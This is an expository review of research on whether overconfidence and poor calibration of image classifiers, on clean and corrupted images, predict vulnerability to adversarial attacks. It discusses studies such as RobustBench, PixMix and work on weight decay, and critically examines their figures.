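A fairer test compares images with the same confidence after temperature scaling. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) came close to this in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They trained three binary classifiers, on cats and dogs, male and female faces, and two kinds of footwear, and built a weakness into each task. For example, the cats-and-dogs training set contained no black cats. After fitting a temperature, they attacked each test image and fitted a curve that predicted from the classifier's confidence how large a change the attack would need. They then checked the labels of the images that had needed the smallest changes relative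 to the curve's prediction.

Among images of cats and dogs, the first 20 that Bennette and colleagues picked contained about four times as many errors as the model's confidence implied, and the first 50 contained more than twice as many. Images picked at random contained about the expected number. An image closer to the boundary than its confidence suggests is therefore more likely to be an overconfident mistake. Neither the ceiling on confidence nor a single logit scale explains this. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) also found more errors than expected, using a version of the search that works for any classifier.

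However, the effect may be limited to extreme cases. Each search in the 2020 study chose 50 images out of 2,000, and its advantage was already shrinking by the fiftieth. The planted weaknesses may also have made such mistakes easier to find.

### From images to networks

An odd image, such as a handwritten 9 with the label "3" or a shirt that looks like a dress, is likely both to be near any network's decision boundary and to lead to a confident mistake. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) scored images in five ways, including boundary distance and the average confidence of many networks, in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, the source of Qin and colleagues' distance ranking. The five scores gave largely similar results for which images were typical and which were outliers, and they partly matched people's choices of the best and worst examples of a class.

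The agreement was not complete. Images of the digit 1 in MNIST are easy to classify, and networks classify them with extremely high confidence, but a small change is enough to turn a 1 into another digit. These images are fragile but are not a source of overconfidence. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that even a very large margin at an image does not limit how sharply a classifier's logits can change nearby.

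Odd images may explain much of the link between overconfidence and vulnerability within a network, but they can't explain why one network is easier to fool than another on the same test set. The claim that Galloway and colleagues made in 2018 is about differences between networks. The invented example below shows how comparing images within a network can give a different result from comparing networks. Each network has two equal groups of images, and every image in a group is at the same distance from the boundary.

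| Network | Group | Boundary distance | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near | 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| A | Far | 0.3 | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| B | Near | 0.6 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| B | Far | 1.0 | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

Within each network, images closer to the boundary have more overconfidence, as Qin and colleagues found. Both networks are 82% accurate on clean images. B is overconfident by 12.5 points on average and A by 6, but B is much harder to fool. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 can change A's answer on every image and B's on none, so robust accuracy is 0% for A and 82% for B. Someone who used the pattern within each network to choose between the two would wrongly pick A because it is less overconfident.

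Real networks behave similarly when we look at margins instead of overconfidence. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured the margin and boundary distance of every test image on 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They ranked the images by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two measures put at least 84% of pairs of images in the same order. For the other two, it was 0.28 and 0.43. The strength of the correlation did not depend on how robust the network was.

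The margin that indicates vulnerability, however, varied greatly between networks. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 had margins below 1.69 on a wide ResNet with 61.0% robust accuracy, and below 11.04 on a ResNet-18 with 36.9%. A margin of 5 would therefore suggest a fairly safe image on the first network and a vulnerable one on the second. Although the margin is a good guide to which images are vulnerable on either network, it would be a bad way to judge which network is more vulnerable. Finding out whether overconfidence does any better would require comparing many networks.

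### Labels that depend on boundary distance

The ten groups contained only clean photographs, whereas the 2018 claim is about noisy images. Qin and colleagues also tested corrupted images, but they did so to evaluate a training method that uses boundary distance to improve calibration.

Ordinary training treats every label as certain, with a probability of 100% for the correct class. *Label smoothing* moves a little of this probability to the other classes. If p is the original label, written as a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, and there are Z classes, the softened label is

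p̃ = p(1 − ε) + ε/Z

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing assigns 91% to the correct class and 1% to each of the others. Qin and colleagues gave easily attacked images softer labels than the rest, so that the network would learn to classify them with less confidence.

They first measured boundary distances on an ordinary network with the same architecture, and used them to divide both the training images and a set of held-out images into ten groups. After each pass through the training data, they compared confidence with accuracy in every held-out group r and adjusted qᵣ, the probability that the labels of the matching training group give to the correct class:

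qᵣ ← qᵣ − α(confᵣ − accᵣ)

For CIFAR-10 they set α to 0.005. For instance, if a held-out group had 85% confidence and 65% accuracy, one pass would lower qᵣ from 100% to 99.9%. The labels keep softening until the gap closes, and harden again if the group becomes underconfident.

The next table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, on two collections of corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C.

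| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing, same for every image | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing by boundary distance | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Five ordinary networks, averaged | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the labels depend on boundary distance. Making the labels depend on it cut the remaining error by a third on CIFAR-10-C and by about a seventh on ImageNet-C. Distances measured on clean images therefore help a network estimate its uncertainty on corrupted ones.

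The method looks less impressive next to temperature scaling, which those two comparisons leave out. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ordinary training had an ECE of 18.2, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 14.0. Smoothing by distance reduced it to 14.2, or to 13.2 when Qin and colleagues remeasured the distances during training, which takes far more computing time.

These results give only limited support to the 2018 claim. An engineer following Galloway and colleagues would infer vulnerability from confidence, but this method uses vulnerability to correct confidence. Qin and colleagues also did not report whether the better-calibrated networks were harder to fool.

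### What a label flip requires

A network that is confident about an image may still label it differently after a slight blur or rotation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked whether checking if the label changes gives any information that the confidence doesn't. They applied six mild changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their *consistency score* is high if the label stays the same under most of these changes and the confidence barely shifts.

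They began by proving what has to happen for a label to flip. Suppose an image has margin m and a change to it moves the logits by Δ, a list with one number per class. Before the change, the top class leads every other by at least m. For another class to catch up, the fall in the top logit and the rise in the rival's must add up to at least m. The Euclidean length of Δ is smallest when the two logits share the movement equally, with m/2 each, and it is then m/√2. So whenever a label flips,

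m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

For a photograph with logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the margin is 2. The smallest change to the logits that can flip the label lowers "cat" to 2 and raises "dog" to 2, a distance of 1.41. A change to the image that moves the logits by less than this cannot change the label, however much it alters the pixels. For every classifier and every kind of change, including an attack, the logits must move by at least the margin divided by √2 to change the label. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies both sides of this inequality equally.

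Confidence largely reflects the left side of the inequality and gives no direct information about the right. Checking whether labels flip can therefore improve on the network's original output only if wrongly labelled images move differently from correctly labelled ones with the same logits.

### Why stability adds little on clean images

Kalita and Singh measured how well each score separates correct predictions from errors using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. The AUROC is 1 if every correct prediction scores higher than every error, and 0.5 if the ranking is random. For example, if two correct predictions score 0.9 and 0.7 and two errors score 0.8 and 0.6, the correct prediction scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

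On clean images, confidence had a higher average AUROC than the consistency score in every family of networks tested. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the AUROC was 0.876 for confidence and 0.819 for consistency. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish, it was 0.920 for confidence and 0.904 for consistency. Adding the label flips and changes in confidence to a predictor that already used confidence and margin made practically no difference.

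To see why, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and tested whether how far the logits moved separated correct predictions from errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than chance. Mild changes moved the logits of correctly and wrongly labelled images by about the same amount, and the margin mostly determined which labels flipped.

This result seems to conflict with that of Bennette and colleagues, who found extra errors among images that were unusually close to the boundary for their confidence. But an attack searches for the nearest boundary, while a light blur or a small rotation moves an image in a direction unrelated to it, so these mild changes may well miss most of the information that an attack finds. Bennette and colleagues also looked only at the most extreme images.

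### When noise misleads the network

Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on all 19 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. On the four types that add noise, the consistency score was better than the margin at separating correct predictions from errors, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. On blurred images it was worse by about 0.04. The best single check for noisy images was to blur them and see how the prediction changed. This check had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

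Adding stability to confidence raised AUROC most on the corruptions where the networks were most overconfident. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between average overconfidence and this gain was 0.88. On the noise corruptions, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 points, and AUROC rose by 0.13.

This result is the closest here to the original idea that overconfidence in noise is a symptom of fragile predictions. But the 0.88 compares types of corruption, with results averaged over all 14 networks, so it does not establish that networks more overconfident in noise were more fragile. Fragility here also means sensitivity to blurring and other mild changes, not to attacks.

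The gain was also hard to use in practice, because the full gain required labelled examples of the same corruption the network would face. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combined predictor on clean images, the gain on noisy images fell from 0.13 to 0.009. When they fitted it on the other families of corruption, the gain was 0.002. Fitting it on other kinds of noise preserved about half of the 0.13 gain.

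### Attacked images that look safer than clean ones

Kalita and Singh also tried to tell attacked images from clean ones. They had predicted that consistency would do this better than confidence. They attacked the same 14 networks with ten steps of PGD. The AUROC here is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one.

| L∞ limit | Consistency score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
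| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

A value below 0.5 means confidence ranks the images the wrong way round. At 2/255, the attacked image had the higher confidence in 63% of pairs, and at 8/255 in 98%. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, which pushes the image far past the decision boundary, where an undefended network can be more confident than it is about most real photographs. A detector that treated unusually *high* confidence as suspicious would therefore do very well against this attack at 8/255, but an attacker could evade it by stopping just past the boundary.

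Other attacks produce images that the model misclassifies with low confidence. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) argues that an attacker with a limited budget must end up near the decision boundary, with a small margin, because there is a limit to how fast the logits can change. That holds if the network's logits change slowly enough, which is why adversarial training strengthens the detection method. On an undefended network, they can change so steeply that even a budget of 2/255 leads to a large margin on the wrong side of the boundary. FAB, the minimum-change attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used, mostly left margins close to zero. High confidence on attacked images therefore depends partly on the attack's objective and is weak evidence of which clean images were vulnerable.

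Finally, Kalita and Singh attacked four of the networks with full knowledge of the detector. They tried to cause an error while keeping the new label stable under the six mild changes, and used a weight to set the importance of stability.

| L∞ limit | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
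| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, the AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, far below 0.5, because the attacked images had become more stable than clean ones. More than 90% of those attacks failed to change the label, so these values mostly describe images that the attack made stable without fooling the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker using this objective can fool the network or keep the image stable, but can rarely do both.

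The middle weight is more worrying because, at 8/255, the attacker still succeeded on 86% of images and the detector's AUROC dropped to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one such objective, with 20 steps, and don't claim that the detector would withstand a better one.

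## Whether models that are poorly calibrated on corrupted images are easier to fool

Confidence on noisy images can help an engineer choose the safer of two networks only if the more overconfident network is easier to fool. To test this, researchers must measure the same networks' calibration on corrupted images and their resistance to a strong attack. Several of the largest comparisons measured calibration only on clean images, so they test the claim indirectly at best.

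### How calibration changes as corruption grows

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early test of calibration on corrupted images in 2019, using CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply each corruption at five strengths. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) summarise the result in *PixMix*, writing that networks are "markedly less calibrated under distribution shift". The networks that Kalita and Singh tested in 2026 were still heavily overconfident on noisy images.

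The linear classifier from the rescaling example shows how this can happen. Every clean image has a margin of 2 and lies 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated until we add noise.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 86.3% | 84.9% | −1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 8.1 points |
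| 1 | 64.6% | 88.5% | 23.9 points |

Mild noise moves many copies closer to the decision boundary, so confidence falls a little. Heavy noise moves many copies far from the boundary, on either the correct or the wrong side, so confidence rises again while accuracy keeps falling. The boundary stays 0.5 from every clean image at every noise level. Overconfidence that grows with the noise is therefore not a sign of vulnerability by itself, and a comparison between networks has to use the same noise for all of them.

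Qin and colleagues found that some networks stay much better calibrated than others on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. The 2018 claim depends on whether those networks also resist attack better.

### Seventy-one pairs of networks

Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The ordinary networks had a robust accuracy of zero. On CIFAR-10, which accounted for most of the pairs, the adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies between 41% and 67%.

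The results most relevant to the claim about noisy images are in an appendix, where Grabinski and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 pairs on CIFAR-10-C at the fourth of its five strengths. The adversarially trained networks were generally much less confident in their wrong predictions. Their confidence also mostly distinguished right predictions from wrong ones better. The exceptions were fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which all change an image's colours or overall range of light and dark.

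This agrees with what Galloway and colleagues would predict, but it is weaker support than it looks. A network that is less confident in all its predictions is also less confident in its errors, even if its confidence is far below its accuracy.

The pairs are also limited evidence because every network in the robust group has had adversarial training, which changes many properties at once. Any property it changes will differ between the two groups, whether or not that property is related to vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, for instance, ordinary networks usually have higher clean accuracy than their robust partners, but this doesn't show that high clean accuracy makes a network easy to fool. A stronger test would be to check whether the less overconfident networks within the robust group are harder to attack.

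Some pairs also differ in training data and accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR networks without extra data, even when the robust partner had used some. One ordinary network reached 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its robust partner reached 85.1%.

### A calibration error that cannot be right

Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE on clean images of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. A value of 0.67 is impossible under the usual definition if the ordinary networks are as accurate and confident as the rest of the paper shows.

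To see why, take any group of predictions. Accuracy and confidence are both at most 1, so the gap between them can't be larger than their combined shortfall from 1:

|acc − conf| ≤ (1 − acc) + (1 − conf)

Averaging over all the groups gives

ECE ≤ error rate + (1 − average confidence)

A network with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 97% has an ECE of at most 0.08. An ECE of 0.67 at that accuracy would require an average confidence of 38% or lower. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies between 76% and 96%, and Grabinski and colleagues describe nearly all of them as highly confident in both their right and wrong predictions.

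The formula printed in the paper doesn't explain the number. It is a standard one, with an adjustable exponent p:

ECE_p = ( E[ |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|^p ] )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ECE. A larger p gives more weight to the widest gaps, so a few unusual images could give an ordinary network a high value. Grabinski and colleagues do not say which p they used or how they grouped the predictions. But a larger p should also raise the value for the adversarially trained networks, and their value of 0.19 is close to what other researchers found for similar networks with the usual formula.

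The results under attack also look odd. PGD makes ordinary networks misclassify almost every image, so their ECE should rise from a small value to roughly their average confidence, but the reported mean rises only from 0.67 to 0.68. The paper's text also contradicts the table, stating that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated than ordinary ones, especially on clean data. Until someone explains the 0.67, it should not count as evidence that ordinary networks are badly calibrated on clean images.

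### Robust networks are often underconfident

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, analyzes the calibration of many of the same CIFAR-10 networks, again only on clean images, and reports the opposite result. The ordinary network had an ECE of 4%, while the networks trained to resist L∞ attacks averaged 21%.

The direction of the calibration error matters more than its size here. Croce and colleagues found the temperature that minimised each network's ECE, and for most of the robust networks it was below 1, so these networks had been *under*confident. The most extreme case was a network trained by Pang and colleagues, which had an ECE of 70%. Its accuracy was about 85%, so its average confidence must have been around 15%, barely above the 10% that a ten-class network would assign by guessing.

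Adversarial training may leave a network underconfident on clean images because it fits the network's confidence to attacked images, which the network often misclassifies. The network is more accurate on clean images, but its confidence may not rise enough to match.

Only two of the networks tested against L∞ attacks were overconfident. One was the ordinary network, which has no resistance to attack. Ding and colleagues trained the other with a method that tries to maximise each image's distance from the decision boundary instead of training at a fixed limit. Grabinski and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 41.4%, the lowest of all the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in their list. This supports the 2018 claim, but only weakly, because it is a single network and is also much narrower than most of the others.

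ECE doesn't measure whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so ranking these networks by ECE would suggest that poor calibration goes with robustness, while ranking them by signed overconfidence would suggest the opposite. Temperature scaling removes much of the difference on either measure, though the robust networks' ECE was still somewhat higher than the ordinary network's afterwards.

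Networks trained to resist L2 attacks followed the same trend, with a few exceptions. One exception had an ECE of 1.4%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network. After temperature scaling, another was slightly better calibrated than the ordinary network, with an ECE of 1.0% compared with 1.1%.

Underconfidence on clean images also complicates comparisons on noisy ones. A robust network might, for example, have 87% accuracy and 66% confidence on clean images. If noise lowered these to 75% and 62%, the network would be underconfident by 13 points and would look safe. A temperature fitted on clean images would raise its clean confidence to about 87%. If its confidence on noisy images then rose to 84%, it would be overconfident by 9 points. The raw and rescaled measures could therefore lead to different conclusions about the networks that matter most, and neither study reports calibration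 on corrupted images after scaling on clean ones.

### What happens across 326 ImageNet networks

Hesse and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, 326 ImageNet networks of many designs. They too measured calibration on clean images only. Their calibration error is the geometric mean of the ECE and the *adaptive calibration error*, which compares probability with frequency for every class rather than just the predicted one. Their attacks were limited to 8/255, and their scores for robustness to attacks and to corruption are both shares of clean accuracy.

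The rank correlation was 0.07 between adversarial robustness and calibration error, and 0.01 between adversarial and corruption robustness. Neither differs significantly from zero. If the networks were independent, a correlation of 0.07 in a sample this size would be compatible with true values between about −0.04 and 0.18. They are not independent, since many are closely related, but a strong link in this collection would still be hard to miss.

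In earlier studies, Grabinski and colleagues had associated adversarial training with better calibration, and Liu and colleagues had reported that networks which resist attacks better also cope better with corruption. Hesse and colleagues found the same links when they repeated the comparisons on networks like those in the earlier studies. For example, the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness rose from 0.01 to 0.65.

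The answer depends on which networks are in the sample. The next table shows why. Each row compares groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect and lists the average for standard networks first. Higher is better for every measure except calibration error.

| Change | Robustness to FGSM and PGD | Robustness to AutoAttack | Robustness to corruption | Calibration error, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
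| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| "A1" training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| Vision-language training | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
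| B-cos layers | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.26 | 0.0033 → 0.0115 |

(Vision-language networks classify an image by matching it to class names, and B-cos layers are a replacement for ordinary ones, designed to make a network easier to interpret.)

Adversarial training greatly increases resistance to attack and, if anything, makes calibration slightly worse. A larger training set nearly halves the calibration error but does little for resistance. Vision-language training and B-cos layers worsen both calibration and resistance. Poor calibration would therefore look like a sign of vulnerability in a sample with many vision-language and B-cos networks, but like a sign of resistance in one with many adversarially trained networks. In a mixed sample, these effects can cancel out.

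The link between the two kinds of robustness disappears in much the same way. Almost all the networks in the comparison modelled on Liu and colleagues had ordinary training, and their designs ranged from old to recent. Newer designs tend to do better at everything. VGG-13, from 2015, scores 0.02 for adversarial robustness and 0.37 for corruption robustness, while ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2021, scores 0.18 and 0.66. An adversarially trained Swin-L scores 0.60 and 0.67, which is far above ViT-B/16 on adversarial robustness but almost the same on corruption robustness. A few dozen networks like that are enough to remove the trend. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness is negative among convolutional networks alone and positive among transformers.

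### Problems behind the calibration figures

The vision-language networks have by far the worst calibration in the table, probably because their logits were far too small when they went into the softmax. A network with 80% accuracy that gives almost the same probability to each of the 1,000 classes has an ECE of about 0.80 and an adaptive calibration error of about 0.0019, so its combined error is about 0.039. SigLIP-L, a vision-language network with 80% accuracy, scores 0.038 in the results of Hesse and colleagues, and several others are just as close to the value that nearly equal probabilities would give. If their logits were too small, the networks were extremely underconfident, and multiplying the logits by a constant would remove much of the error without moving the decision boundary.

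The successful repeat of the comparison by Grabinski and colleagues is also doubtful. It used three older designs, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2, and found an average ECE of 0.27 for the ordinary versions and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones. In the same table of repeats, five ordinary ResNets, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, average 0.04. If both averages include the same ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the WRN-50-2 must have had an ECE above 0.6. Yet in the full results its combined calibration error is 0.0023, slightly lower than its adversarially trained counterpart's 0.0027. The repeat may well have used different versions of the networks.

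Overconfidence alone cannot account for an average ECE of 0.27, because a network's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate, and these three designs have an average error rate of about 25% in the full results. At least one of them must have been underconfident on some of its predictions, and a WRN-50-2 with an ECE above 0.6 would have been underconfident on most of them. Finding that adversarial training improves the calibration of an *under*confident network doesn't support the view that overconfidence is associated with vulnerability.

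A similar doubt applies to the ImageNet results of Grabinski and colleagues. They took their ordinary networks from a public library and list the ResNet-50 with 80.37% accuracy, though another of their tables gives 76.13%. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports a matching 80.4% for the same network trained with a much improved recipe, and that version was released in the same library. If Grabinski and colleagues used it, it differed from its adversarially trained partner in the whole training recipe, not just in the use of adversarial examples.

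### Whether the A1 to A3 recipes resist attack

The A1 recipe in the table also comes from Wightman and colleagues. A1, A2 and A3 combine modern data augmentation and optimisation, and train a network for 600, 300 and 100 passes through the data respectively. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 designs trained with each recipe with ordinary versions. A1 raised average robustness to FGSM and PGD from 0.12 to 0.47, A2 to 0.41 and A3 to 0.32, though none of the recipes uses adversarial examples in training. A SENet-154 trained with A1 scored 0.69, more than the adversarially trained Swin-L. A1 and A2 also improved calibration.

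Taken at face value, this would be some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim, because it would show the same networks becoming both better calibrated and harder to fool. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the longer training moves the decision boundary farther from the images.

Almost all of this apparent gain disappears under AutoAttack, where all three recipes average 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary versions. Hesse and colleagues describe their conclusions as nearly unchanged because 0.05 is still significantly more than 0.03, but a network that keeps 5% of its accuracy is not robust. The adversarially trained networks, by contrast, rose from 0.52 to 0.68. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so this rise suggests that it was run with a limit smaller than 8/255 on changes to the image. The A1 to A3 networks therefore failed against what was probably a smaller change than the one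 they had seemed to withstand.

The decision boundaries of these networks are evidently still close to the images, but FGSM and PGD often failed to find them, and it is unclear why. Raina and colleagues showed that badly scaled logits can cause such failures, but nobody has established that this happened here.

The same networks' scores on corrupted images are also suspicious. An ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, which agrees well with the 39.2% accuracy that *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports for the same design. A ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe keeps only 5%, so its accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to about 4% on corrupted ones. A few ordinary networks also score this low, but their close relatives do not. RegNetY-4GF keeps 2%, while the slightly smaller 3.2GF version keeps 55% and the larger 8GF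 version keeps 57%. An error in how these networks received the corrupted images seems more likely than a real collapse, though this is a guess.

If the guess is right, it affects more than the A1 row. The three recipes supply 57 of the 326 networks. These networks appear highly resistant to attack but have almost no resistance to corruption, so they lower the correlation between the two, and their scores on both are in doubt.

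Replacing the weaker attacks with AutoAttack throughout doesn't settle the question either. Hesse and colleagues report that the significant correlations stayed the same, but nearly all networks without adversarial training now score below 0.1, so their ranking depends on tiny differences near zero. Comparing the vulnerability of these networks would require a measure that still distinguishes between them, such as boundary distance.

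### Calibration and attack measured on the same networks

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, come closer to the right test because they measured calibration on corrupted images as well as clean ones. They adapted nine designs trained on ImageNet to other image datasets in many ways, producing more than 31,000 networks. They tested each network on clean images, on images from related datasets, and on images with 17 types of corruption at five strengths. They also attacked the networks at two L2 limits, but not on the corrupted images. This matters little here because the 2018 claim is about predicting attacks on ordinary photographs.

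Wenzel and colleagues used factor analysis to see which measures go together. This method looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why many measures rise and fall together. For example, if students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, but are no more likely to do well in French, the analysis would find one factor for mathematics and another for French.

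Four factors were enough, with one covering the error rates on clean images, on corrupted images and under attack, and another covering only calibration error. In this large collection, networks that made more mistakes on corrupted images also tended to fail more often under attack, while calibration error was largely separate from both. This result favours Ford and colleagues over Galloway and colleagues.

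The evidence for a link is limited because the error rate under attack normally includes images that a network gets wrong without any attack. Suppose two networks have clean error rates of 10% and 40%, and an attack flips half of each network's correct predictions. Their error rates under attack are 55% and 70%, so the second looks more vulnerable even though the attack was equally effective against both. Differences in ordinary accuracy may therefore explain part of the link between poor calibration on corrupted images and error under attack.

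The analysis could also have missed a link with calibration. It used ECE, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and its method forced the factors to be uncorrelated. Pooling many tasks can also hide links that are positive for some tasks and negative for others. Wenzel and colleagues found that a higher calibration error went with higher accuracy on related datasets for photographs of wild animals from camera traps, but with lower accuracy for satellite images. None of the networks were adapted with adversarial training, so the collection provides little evidence about networks that resist attacks well.

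Measures on corrupted images generally behaved much like the same measures on clean images. Calibration on clean images may therefore be a tolerable substitute when no measurement on corrupted images is available, although it can't reveal overconfidence that appears only on noisy images.

### Eight ways of training one network

Hendrycks and colleagues provide a smaller but tidier comparison, which varies the training method and keeps the dataset fixed. Their method, PixMix, blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns. They compared it with ordinary training and six other methods, most of which alter the training images. Mixup, for example, averages two photographs and their labels, and Cutout blanks out a square.

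They measured calibration by the root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each group before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The CIFAR figures very probably come from corrupted images. Ordinary training has an error of 22.7 on CIFAR-10, far above the 4% ECE in the *RobustBench* analysis and much nearer to the 16.7 that Qin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C. The attack used 20 steps of PGD with a small limit of 2/255. The figures below are errors on CIFAR-10, so lower is better.

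| Training | Corrupted images | Calibration | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 22.7 | 91.3 |
| CutMix | 26.5 | 18.6 | 92.1 |
| Cutout | 25.9 | 17.8 | 96.0 |
| AutoAugment | 22.2 | 14.8 | 95.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 25.1 | 13.0 | 92.9 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 12.1 | 93.3 |
| AugMix | 12.4 | 9.4 | 86.8 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 3.7 | 82.1 |

PixMix and AugMix have the lowest calibration error and are the hardest to fool, as the 2018 claim predicts. But they also make the fewest mistakes on corrupted images, so the rival view predicts the same result. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation with error under attack is 0.38 for calibration error and 0.36 for error on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, they are 0.31 and 0.54. With only eight methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

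Among the other six methods, the pattern reverses. Ordinary training has the worst calibration but the lowest error under attack, while Mixup nearly halves the calibration error but raises the error under attack by two percentage points. Without PixMix and AugMix, the correlation on CIFAR-10 between calibration error and error under attack drops to −0.49, and the correlation between error on corrupted images and error under attack drops to −0.54. All six methods are nearly defenceless, however. They still classify only 4% to 9% of images correctly under a very small attack, and even that may be an overestimate because PGD was the only attack used.

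## Whether reducing overconfidence makes a model harder to fool

Comparisons between existing networks can show that overconfidence and vulnerability occur together, but not whether one causes the other. Training experiments are a better test because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. If overconfidence makes a network vulnerable, any training method that removes the overconfidence should also make the network harder to fool. Alternatively, some other property may cause both. In that case, training that removes this property should reduce both, but training that only lowers confidence should leave the network as vulnerable as before.

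Rescaling a trained network's logits changes its confidence without moving the decision boundary, so its confidence after training can't be what makes it easy to fool. Its confidence during training might contribute, because it affects how much each image still adds to the loss, and therefore where the boundary ends up.

### How weight decay affects the boundary

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, work this out for a linear classifier with two classes. Let d be the distance from an image to the boundary, counted as negative if the image is on the wrong side, and let ‖w‖ be the norm of the weights. The image's margin in favour of the correct class is ‖w‖d, and its loss is

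loss = log(1 + exp(−‖w‖d))

The norm affects how much each image influences the boundary during training, because an image's influence is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. Take two correctly classified images at distances of 0.1 and 1 from the boundary. With a norm of 4, the wrong class gets 40% for the near image and 1.8% for the far one, so the near image has about 22 times as much influence. With a norm of 1, the figures are 48% and 27%, and the near image has less than twice as much influence. Weight decay keeps the norm small, so the boundary depends on typical cats and dogs instead of on a few unusual images close to it.

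Adversarial training shifts the loss rather than rescaling it. A worst-case change of Euclidean length ε brings every image closer to the boundary by ε:

loss = log(1 + exp(−‖w‖(d − ε)))

With ε = 0.2, an image at a distance of 0.5 counts as if it were at 0.3. If ε exceeds most of the distances, nearly all the images count as being on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Too much weight decay only makes the classifier fit the data poorly, so Galloway and colleagues consider weight decay the sounder method.

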